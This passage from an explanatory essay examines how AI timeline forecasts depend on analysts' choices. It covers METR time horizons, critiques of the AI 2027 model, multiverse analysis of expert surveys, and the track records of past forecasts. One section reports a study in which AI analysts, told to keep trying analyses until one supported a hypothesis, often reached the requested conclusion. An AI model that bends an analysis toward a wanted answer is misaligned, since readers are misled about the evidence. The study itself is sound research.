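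*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a new version of METR's chart, on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. The table treats that week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, because METR's best-known chart uses the 50% threshold. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, depending on how the easy tasks are treated, so the last two rows assume it is a fifth.

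| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 |
| 40 hours at 50%, November 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 40 hours at 50%, November 2026 | 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| 8 hours at 80%, November 2026 | 3.6 months | March 2028 | April 2029 |
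| 8 hours at 80%, November 2026 | 7 months | June 2029 | July 2031 |

All twelve dates lie within about four years of each other, compared with the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL. The range is narrow mainly because the twelve dates are close to the present. Counted from November 2026, the longest wait is still about eight times the shortest.

The doubling time matters most for distant targets, and forecasters disagree about how long the fast trend will last. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) used a large share of computing power and could no longer expand as quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

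New data has already moved this kind of forecast a good deal. In 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* used a doubling time of 170 days to project 80% success on month-long tasks in four years, in 2029. The fast trend now gives March 2028 for the same target, mostly because its doubling time is shorter.

The table also depends on the assumption that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

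Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those for internal work. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would delay every date in the table by 18 months on the fast trend. The delay would be longer if horizons on real work also grow more slowly, as Naam argues they did at OpenAI between June and October. So the definition of a "task" changes the date more than any statistical choice METR tested.

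### The curve in AI 2027

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 used the same kind of extrapolation and added an assumption that growth might speed up. It estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) worked through the code and reconstructed the equations, which the forecasters had not written out.

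One of the model's two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. Both gave probabilities of about 40% each to steady exponential growth and to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model then added a few months for costs to fall and allowed for AI speeding up AI research.

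On the accelerating curve, the time needed for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

As n grows, this approaches 45 months but never exceeds it, so the curve completes infinitely many doublings in less than four years and the horizon becomes infinite. The next table shows how long the curve takes to reach the two forecasters' targets with values other than 10%, before any adjustment for cost or faster research.

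| Each doubling is shorter by | Jurkovic's target (250 hours) | Lifland's target (20,000 hours) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 20% | 20 months | 22 months | 22.5 months |

With steady growth, Lifland's target, which is eighty times Jurkovic's, takes 28 months longer to reach. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the gap is only eight months. Assuming accelerating growth therefore removes most of the effect of the forecasters' disagreement about what a superhuman coder has to be able to do.

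The starting point, which is the forecast's main measurement, hardly matters either. A Reddit user made it 60 billion times smaller, changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulated arrival dates still peaked in 2026, with a median of 2035. On the accelerating curve alone, that change delays Jurkovic's target from 29 months to 45, whereas on the steady curve it would delay it to 17 years. Yet the original model put no uncertainty range around the 10%.

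titotal accepted that a curve can be a useful approximation for a few years even if it later becomes absurd. The model also switched to another method once AI reached the required horizon. What titotal wanted was a good reason to use this curve, and the write-up gave three.

One argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion, because older models were finished earlier than the chart suggests, which makes recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for AI, which has far more examples of short tasks to learn from. The last argument was that horizons had recently been doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven.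 A permanent switch to a faster but steady rate, or a temporary spurt, would explain that just as well.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the trend for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date.

Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before publication. He agreed with some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up, but disagreed on methodological and philosophical points. A revised version of the model, released in June 2025, put a range around the 10%. titotal thought the revision answered some of the objections but that most still applied.

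Later measurements have not shown which curve is right. The accelerating curve takes 14 months to go from a horizon of 15 minutes to Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, and the steady curve takes 16. A twofold error in the measured horizon would shift these times by about four months, so both curves fit what happened. The curves reach Lifland's target three years apart, and that difference came entirely from the forecasters' judgement.

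### What changed the forecasts in 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when the Automated Coder milestone will be reached. In the new model, progress depends on effective compute instead of calendar time, but the target is still set using METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone was late 2029.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. The reasons listed by the AI Futures Project included both new data and changed judgement. METR had expanded its collection of tasks and tested several new models. The two forecasters also cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, partly because of the new results and partly because they reassessed the old ones.

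Kokotajlo also made a change based purely on judgement, reducing the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one after being impressed by Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone moves the date six months earlier, about a third of the total shift. But Lifland's date moved about as far without that change, so the faster trend probably accounts for most of the shift.

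In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of setting the target, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred uplift because people disagree less about what level an Automated Coder would correspond to. In the simplest version, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20:

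5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months, or May 2028

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the current uplift. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 in an internal survey, which is probably an overestimate. The formula gives spring 2030 with a starting value of 1.04 and September 2027 with a starting value of 4, so disagreement about the current uplift alone moves the date by about two and a half years.

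All the methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the forecasters called a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. But the same person chose the inputs for each method, so the methods are not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kokotajlo used a five-month doubling time, which was longer than the survey data suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher.

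These were the three forecasters' final forecasts for the Automated Coder, on the assumption that companies go as fast as they can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasts' dates for a 10% probability are within five months of each other, but their dates for a 90% probability are 40 years apart. Quoting only the medians hides most of this difference, which is about what happens if progress is slow.

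The forecasts moved again in November, this time mainly because of one piece of outside evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

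Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

If AI's share were 50%, the result would be 1.45. With the share at 80% and the overall speed-up at either end of METR's wider range, it would be 1.08 or 2.5. The 80% is a judgement, while the 1.9 is a measurement that depends on how METR analysed it.

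The AI Futures Model had not predicted this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which that speed-up occurred. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median became later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

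Keeping only the matching runs is a standard way to update a model, but it works well only if the model is roughly right. A result so unlikely under the model suggests that the model may be wrong, and it leaves only a small and possibly unrepresentative group of runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

The forecasters also tried simpler extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their final date moved forward because of new data, but they used judgment to decide how far to trust a model that the same data had just contradicted.

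### Do models remove the choices?

Explicit models require most of the same choices as surveys. The modeler still has to specify the event, decide which evidence counts and combine the results. The modeler also has to choose the shape of future growth, which surveys leave to each respondent.

Forecasts computed from models and trends do let readers test how much each choice matters. Because the code was public, titotal could show that part of a famous forecast depended on a single 10% assumption, and Lifland could respond by changing the model. Nobody can test an ESPAI respondent's answer of "20 years" in this way when the respondent gave no reasons. The sensitivity checks also show which choices matter most. Different ways of fitting METR's curve mostly move a date by a few months, while different assumptions about the target, the growth curve or the relevance of METR's tasks can move it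 by years.

Outsiders can check a computed forecast only if they can see its inputs. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The published forecast for 2027 therefore rests on a guess that readers cannot check, even though the equations around it are public. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI forecasting models, including their core assumptions, as rigorously as climate and economic models are tested. A physicist with a blog tested the *AI 2027* model in their spare time, two months after about a million people had visited the website.

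## What does a multiverse analysis of these forecasts show?

METR's checks on its time horizons changed one choice at a time. That is a good way to test whether a choice matters, but it doesn't show how choices combine. If naming a different event makes the wait 3.5 times as long, and changing the form of the question doubles it, we still don't know what happens when both change. A multiverse analysis runs every combination and reports all the results. Even with only four combinations from the 2023 ESPAI, the wait for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranges from 20 years to at least 70.

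### How the method works

Steegen et al. (2016) gave the method its name in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. It has four steps:

1. List every choice that lies between the raw answers and the result.
2. For each choice, keep the options that a reasonable researcher could defend.
3. Compute the result for every combination of options, leaving out combinations that contradict themselves.
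4. Display all the results, together with the choices behind each.

Their example was the study of fertility and political attitudes mentioned in the opening section. They found five ways to sort women into high and low fertility, two ways to estimate when a woman's next period would start, and three ways to decide who counted as single. There were also three possible rules on irregular cycles and two on women who were unsure of their dates. For the first of the study's two samples, that makes:

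5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations

Sixty of these were inconsistent, which left 120. Some, for example, used a woman's own estimate of her cycle length to predict her next period, but a calculated length to decide whether to exclude her.

The original study reported that fertility affected the religiosity of single women and women in relationships differently, with a p-value of 0.012. Only 7 of the 120 combinations (6%) gave a significant result, close to the 5% expected on average if there were no effect. Results from the second sample were less clear. The effect on religiosity was significant in 42% of the combinations, and the effect on which presidential candidate women would donate to was significant in 57%.

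The full set of results also helped to trace the problem to an ambiguous answer in the question about relationships. "Dating or involved with only one partner" could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. The effect on social attitudes was almost always significant when Steegen et al. counted these women as single, but never when they counted them as being in relationships. A clearer answer option would have removed this choice and cut the 120 combinations to 40. Steegen et al. call this "deflating" the multiverse, and they urge researchers who study fertility effects to work hard at it. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, stops them from choosing an analysis to suit the results. It doesn't deflate the multiverse, though, and readers still see only one combination.

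*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduces a closely related method that includes only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. A specification curve plots the results from lowest to highest, with marks under each one for the options that produced it. If all the marks for one option are at the left end, that option is responsible for the low results. The method also tests whether the results as a whole are more extreme than expected if there were no effect. Forecasts have no equivalent of "no effect", so a multiverse of AI timelines can only describe how the results vary.

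### Same question or different question?

The most important decision is which results belong in the same multiverse. *Multicurious*, a recent guide by Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between defensible and equivalent options. An option is defensible if it would pass peer review on its own. Two defensible options are equivalent if a researcher can treat them as interchangeable for the purpose at hand. For instance, psychologists can score a test by the share of correct answers, or by a measure that corrects for a habit of favouring one response. Both are common and defensible, but they measure different things, so a difference between the two scores doesn't show that either is fragile.

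The guide builds on *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021), which examines what makes a choice arbitrary. The paper sorts alternatives into equivalent, not equivalent and uncertain. Equivalent options belong in the same multiverse, but options that change the estimand need separate ones.

This rule settles some cases easily for AI forecasts. Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions both ask for points on the same curve, so their answers can be analyzed together, as can results from different fitted distributions. A forecast of extinction has to be analyzed separately from a forecast that a tenth of humanity will die, and an AGI date that assumes AGI will arrive has to be analyzed separately from one that doesn't.

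Nobody knows whether respondents thought of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as one event or two. Reporting their dates separately is safer, because readers who consider them the same event can average the dates, but can't recover the dates from an average.

Whether different groups of forecasters belong in the same analysis depends on what the number is supposed to estimate. Superforecasters' answers are irrelevant to an estimate of what AI researchers believe, but both groups' answers are evidence about the probability that AI causes human extinction, so an analyst estimating that probability could reasonably use either. Headlines seldom make clear which quantity is being estimated. "AI researchers see a 5% chance" describes opinion, but most people who repeat it mean to make a claim about the risk.

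### A small multiverse of ESPAI answers

The 2023 ESPAI suits this method because Grace and colleagues assigned both the event and the form of the question at random. These are the median waits until a 50% chance, using the raw answers that Adamczewski lists:

| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | more than 50 years |

The last cell has no exact number because the survey asked about no year beyond the fiftieth, for which the median probability of FAOL was only 10%. An analyst could fill the gap by extrapolation. If the chance of FAOL stays the same every year, a 10% chance within 50 years becomes 50% after 329 years:

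50 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) = 329

The fixed-probabilities group gave median dates of 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance, which suggests a steeper curve. Stretching the 50 years in the same proportion gives 50 × 70/40, or about 88 years. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, so the raw answers support only "more than 50".

At the 10% level, the survey provides all four numbers:

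| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 years | 10 years |
| FAOL | 40 years | 50 years |

The choices interact. Switching from HLMI to FAOL multiplies the wait by eight in the fixed-probabilities form but only by five in the fixed-years form. Switching forms doubles the wait for HLMI but adds only a quarter to it for FAOL. Testing each choice separately from the 5 years in the top left, then multiplying the effects, would predict 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 years for the bottom right, where the actual figure is 50.

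The published analysis adds a third choice, because it fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves instead of taking the median answer. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the results are:

| | Median of raw answers | Average of fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 20 years | 17 years |
| Fixed years | 40 years | 34 years |

This time the choices don't interact. The fixed-years form doubles the wait under either method, and the published method shortens it by 15% in either form. Most of that 15% probably comes from averaging, since the type of fitted curve makes little difference.

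Across these tables, every 50% date for HLMI is between 17 and 40 years away, and both dates for FAOL are more than 50 years away. No combination of question form and summary gives a date for HLMI as late as either date for FAOL, so a reader who knows only that a date came from ESPAI should first find out which event it refers to.

Anyone who wants a larger multiverse can run one, because Adamczewski published code in which the user sets the event, the type of curve, the measure of fit and the method of aggregation. Adamczewski tried three standard families of curve (gamma, Weibull and generalised gamma), each with two measures of fit. The flexible curves need no measure of fit because they pass through every point. That makes seven ways to fit the answers, and with two events, two question forms and two methods of aggregation there are:

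7 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 56 specifications

By the rule about estimands, they form two multiverses of 28, one for each event.

The earlier analyses depended on code notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. When Adamczewski reran the original method with new code, the HLMI date was 2047, as published, but the FAOL date was 2110 instead of 2116. Adamczewski gives no reason for the difference. Six years is small next to the 69-year gap between the two published dates, but switching between the median and the average moves the HLMI date by about as much.

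### Which choices matter most?

The table below ranks the choices by how much they change the headline statistic. The ratios for dates compare waiting times from the year of the survey, while those for catastrophe risk compare probabilities, so the two sets can't be ranked against each other.

| Number | Choice | Options compared | Ratio | Kind of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Event named | HLMI or FAOL | 3.5 to 3.9 | random assignment |
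| Date | Question form | fixed probabilities or fixed years, for HLMI | 2 | random assignment |
| Date | Aggregation | averaged curves or median answer, for HLMI | 1.2 | same answers, reanalysed |
| Date | Fitted distribution | gamma or other curves | about 1 | same answers, reanalysed |
| Risk | Response format | percentages, or odds with examples | 600,000 | same people, asked twice |
| Risk | Group asked | XPT superforecasters or experts | 5 to 12.5 | different samples |
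| Risk | Mean or median | ESPAI's extinction questions | 1.8 to 3.2 | same answers, reanalysed |
| Risk | Wording | general or loss-of-control question | 2 for medians, 1.2 for means | random assignment |

The kind of comparison determines what a ratio can prove. When respondents are randomly assigned different questions, the groups should differ only by chance and by the question, so the question must have caused any large difference. Reanalysing the same answers isolates the cause even better, because only the arithmetic changes.

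The ratio for different groups is harder to interpret. The XPT gave everyone the same question and deadline, but researchers can't randomly assign people to be superforecasters or experts. The two groups differ in training, careers and probably temperament. The ratio shows how much the number changes when a writer quotes one group instead of the other, but not why the groups disagree. It is also imprecise, because the 12.5 depends on the answers of only 15 experts.

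The ratio of 600,000 has a different weakness, because that experiment changed more than the format.

The range given for wording hides another interaction. ESPAI's three randomly assigned questions about extinction or disempowerment produced these results:

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | 10% | 19.4% |
| Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Asking about loss of control doubles the median risk estimate but raises the mean by only a fifth. The medians exaggerate the effect because answers cluster at 5% and 10%. By choosing among these six numbers, a writer could accurately report the same survey as showing a risk of 5% or one nearly four times as high.

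### Why the ranking can change

These ratios divide the highest result by the lowest, so adding an option can increase a ratio but never reduce it. A choice can therefore look important just because somebody tested many options for it.

Aggregation is near the bottom of the list for dates only because the table leaves out the average of the years that respondents named. For a 50% chance of HLMI, that average was 1,310 years, while the averaged curves gave 17 years. Including this average would raise the ratio for aggregation from 1.2 to about 77 and put it at the top, far above the event. Leaving it out is easy to justify, since a few absurdly large answers determine the result.

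The same applies to the event. In LEAP's 2026 round, experts put AGI 24 years away and reliable success on day-long software tasks 4 years away. Counting both as "human-level AI" raises the ratio for the event to six. Most people would call those two different questions, so the rule about estimands has to come before any ranking.

For catastrophe risk, the ranking of choices by importance depends on whether the odds format counts as a fair way to ask the question. If it is excluded, the most important choice is which group to ask. The argument for excluding it is that researchers have tested it only on the public, while headline figures usually come from experts. However, nobody has shown that the format wouldn't affect experts' answers too.

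The ranking also depends on which part of the curve people care about. The average and the median differ much more at the ends of the curve than at 50%. If a government wanted to know the chance of automation by 2030, aggregation would matter far more than it does in the table.

### Who decides what counts as reasonable?

Most criticism of multiverse analysis concerns which analysis options are included. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over teenagers' use of digital technology. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that any link with well-being was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of those choices, ran their own analysis on the same data, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls. Both teams had tried many specifications, but they still disagreed about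 which ones to include.

In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer's co-author Jessica Hullman sees no reason why researchers should find it easier to agree on a multiverse than on a single analysis. A group that can't agree on one analysis is unlikely to agree on the many choices that define a multiverse.

A similar dispute could arise about AI. Someone who thinks the danger is close could argue that FAOL questions confuse people, and publish a multiverse in which every date is within 40 years. A sceptic could argue that HLMI questions make people forget the hardest jobs, and publish one in which every date is more than 50 years away. Both analyses would look thorough, and each person could honestly claim to have run every specification they considered reasonable.

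Precedent offers a partial solution. Steegen et al. took most of their options from earlier papers by the researchers whose study they were examining, which made it hard for those researchers to call the options unreasonable. An analysis of AI forecasts could likewise admit only options that some published survey has used. But Müller and Bostrom published mean years alongside their medians, so this rule would admit the mean, which fails badly on the ESPAI data.

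Short and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the list of options, with reasons, before computing anything, because otherwise they could quietly drop results they dislike. It is too late to do this for the 2023 ESPAI because its answers are already public, but the organisers of the next survey could publish their list before sending invitations.

#### Weak options and near-copies

Poor options can distort the results in either direction. Including the 1,310-year average makes the forecasts look worthless, although the problem is the averaging and not what researchers believe. *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, from a methods textbook by Daniel Nettle, warns that hundreds of specifications no reasonable person would propose don't reveal anything about the good ones. Rohrer and colleagues add that the number of analyses can be persuasive in itself, and that a critic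 may be unable to check hundreds of them for separate flaws.

Near-identical specifications make a result look more robust than it is. Seven ways of fitting a curve to the same answers will give similar dates, but together they amount to only one piece of evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant specifications for this reason.

#### Counting specifications

The results of a multiverse have no natural weights. Readers tend to assume that a result is more likely to be right if more specifications produce it. Researchers who study how people read these charts call this mistake the "illusion of probability". In the small ESPAI multiverse, for example, the four raw medians put the 50% date at 2043, 2063, 2093 and some time after 2073, so one in four is before 2060. Adding the two published values for HLMI, 2040 and 2057, raises that to three in six. If all seven ways of fitting a curve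 gave roughly those two dates, counting each fit separately would raise it to 15 in 18. The share before 2060 would then have risen from 25% to 83%, although the survey answers were the same throughout.

The alternative is to treat every result in the multiverse as possible and none as more probable than another. Short and colleagues favour this reading, which avoids the problem with counting. But it makes the choice of specifications even more important, because one eccentric specification widens the range as much as a good one. Most people also want to know which result to believe, and they can't learn that from a range of 17 years to more than 70.

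As a compromise for their own example, Steegen et al. suggested averaging the p-values across all the combinations. This gives every specification equal weight, which they thought fair when all the options seem equally plausible. Few people would accept equal weights for AI timelines. The FAOL group's dates deserve more weight if the questions about surgeons and truck drivers made the group think harder, and less if those questions misled it. The survey can't show which happened, so any weights would come from the analyst's judgement.

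### Is it still worth doing?

Rohrer and colleagues think a multiverse analysis can be useful, provided that nobody takes the results too seriously. They compare it to the textbook formula for a poll's margin of error, which leaves out many sources of error but is a useful starting point. How strict the list of options has to be depends on the purpose.

An estimate of when human-level AI will arrive must not combine specifications with different estimands, but a criticism of a headline can fairly combine them if writers really do choose between them, as they do here. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Although HLMI and FAOL are different questions, choosing between them moved the date by decades, and readers of those six articles weren't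 shown that choice.

A multiverse analysis can also support a conclusion. Rohrer and two colleagues used a specification curve to examine whether birth order affects narrow personality traits such as willingness to take risks. For almost every trait, the great majority of specifications showed no significant difference. Such a result is convincing because a critic can reject many of the analytic choices and still get the same answer. The ESPAI dates are not this robust when the analysis includes both HLMI and FAOL. They are more robust for HLMI alone, where every version puts the 50% date between 2040 and 2063, but a 23-year range is still wide for planning.

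The most practical use of a multiverse analysis may be to find out what to fix in a study. A clearer question about relationships would have removed two-thirds of the combinations in the fertility study. In ESPAI, asking about an event that every respondent understood the same way would remove the largest source of variation in the dates, whereas a better curve-fitting method would change almost nothing.

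### When AI does the analysis

AI agents have made it much easier to run many specifications. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact estimand, and left the rest of the analysis to them. They used four language models and three datasets, on red cards in football, the effect of AI help on programmers' speed, and the political views of people who watch television news. They also gave each analyst one of five personas. Some analysts got a neutral persona, some were told that the hypothesis was implausible, and some that it was plausible. The other two personas told analysts to look for supporting evidence, and the more extreme one openly encouraged them to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis.

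In nearly 5,000 runs, analysts with the same data often reached opposite conclusions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher for the most extreme persona than for the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Merely telling analysts that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, so most of the gap came from the instruction to search for support.

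Another AI model audited every run and rejected a third of them, including 57% of those by the most extreme persona. This reduced the personas' influence but didn't remove it. Some of the analysts looking for a particular answer found it by methods the auditor considered sound.

A complete description of the method leaves much less room for this. Bertran and colleagues asked AI analysts to follow the written method of one human team that had analysed the football data, and to depart from it only with good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the human team's result. That was one team and one dataset, but it suggests an easy test for forecasting surveys. If many AI analysts followed the published description of ESPAI's method and got different dates, the description must have left out choices that affect the dates.

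Using AI can also make results look too consistent. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeat an experiment in which 164 human teams had tested six hypotheses on the same 720 million financial trades. The model's estimates were much less spread out than the human teams' estimates, and on the more complex hypotheses they were also systematically different. The model kept making the same few choices, usually estimating trends in one particular way and rarely removing outliers, while the human teams varied more. Other OpenAI models made similar choices.

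The two studies are compatible, because Bertran and colleagues deliberately varied the models and the instructions, while Huang and colleagues gave one model the same materials as the human teams. Together they suggest that an AI-run multiverse analysis of AI timelines could go wrong in two ways. A single model with a neutral prompt might explore too few options and make the dates look robust. A prompt such as "show how unreliable these forecasts are" might lead it to search for options that spread the dates out. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. That would let readers see whether somebody had steered the analysis, but they would still have to decide whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event.

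## Have the forecasts been accurate, and what stays stable?

A forecast that shifts with the wording of the question is still useful if it comes close to what happens. Nobody can yet check forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but most of these projects also asked about nearer events, and many of those questions now have answers. Forecasters have sometimes judged the pace of AI progress well but have often underestimated it. In the one dataset that allows the comparison, their accuracy had no visible relationship to their views on extinction risk.

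### The milestones of 2016

The first ESPAI asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple Python code. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later. ESPAI's definition of a feasible task gives laboratories up to a year to build the system, so Levermore took the forecasts for 5.5 years ahead. The measure was the Brier score:

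Brier score = average of (p − o)²

p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The researchers scored 0.21. They had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that 10 were, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The score would have worsened to 0.27 if all their waiting times had been multiplied by 1.5, and to 0.29 if they had been divided by 1.5. So the researchers had the overall pace about right.

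The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. A person who gave every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the researchers. Of the eight tasks the researchers gave at least a 50% chance, four had happened, compared with six of the other 24. Text and coding tasks came sooner than they expected, and games and robotics tasks came later.

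Levermore rounded the probabilities down, so a forecast of 10% after three years and 50% after ten counted as 10% after 5.5 years. Levermore suspected that this was unfair to the researchers, but drawing straight lines between their answers instead made no real difference, giving a score of 0.22.

A more important limit is that Levermore could score only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the earliest year in the fixed-years questions was 2026. The good result therefore applies only to the fixed-probabilities form, and the two forms can produce different forecasts. For a song good enough for the US top forty, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 50% chance was ten years away, while the fixed-years group's median probability for that same year was 27.5%.

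*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* found a similar record for Metaculus, whose community forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI had a Brier score of 0.207.

### The XPT underestimated AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given in 2022 to four results that AI went on to achieve:

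| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four, but these are closer to one surprise than four because they all reflect the same improvement in language models. The participants were not cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and carbon capture to be at least 30 times as large as it was.

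The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The institute measured accuracy in standard deviations, and the best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, which is a good reason to quote a group's median rather than one person's forecast.

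But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors these rules.

LEAP's experts have also forecast too low on at least one benchmark. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score meant solving 5 of 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. A model able to solve 20% of such problems would get at least five right about one time in six, and the question counts the best result by any model, so luck may have contributed. Even so,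 the 2030 forecast was probably too low, since a model matched it within weeks.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who expected rapid progress did better on benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers and half of them expecting HLMI by 2030, had predicted how AI would develop during 2025. There were eleven questions, ten of which had a clear outcome. The review mainly compares the median forecast with the result:

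| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
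| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and the other three included both overestimates and underestimates. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still less than actual revenue.

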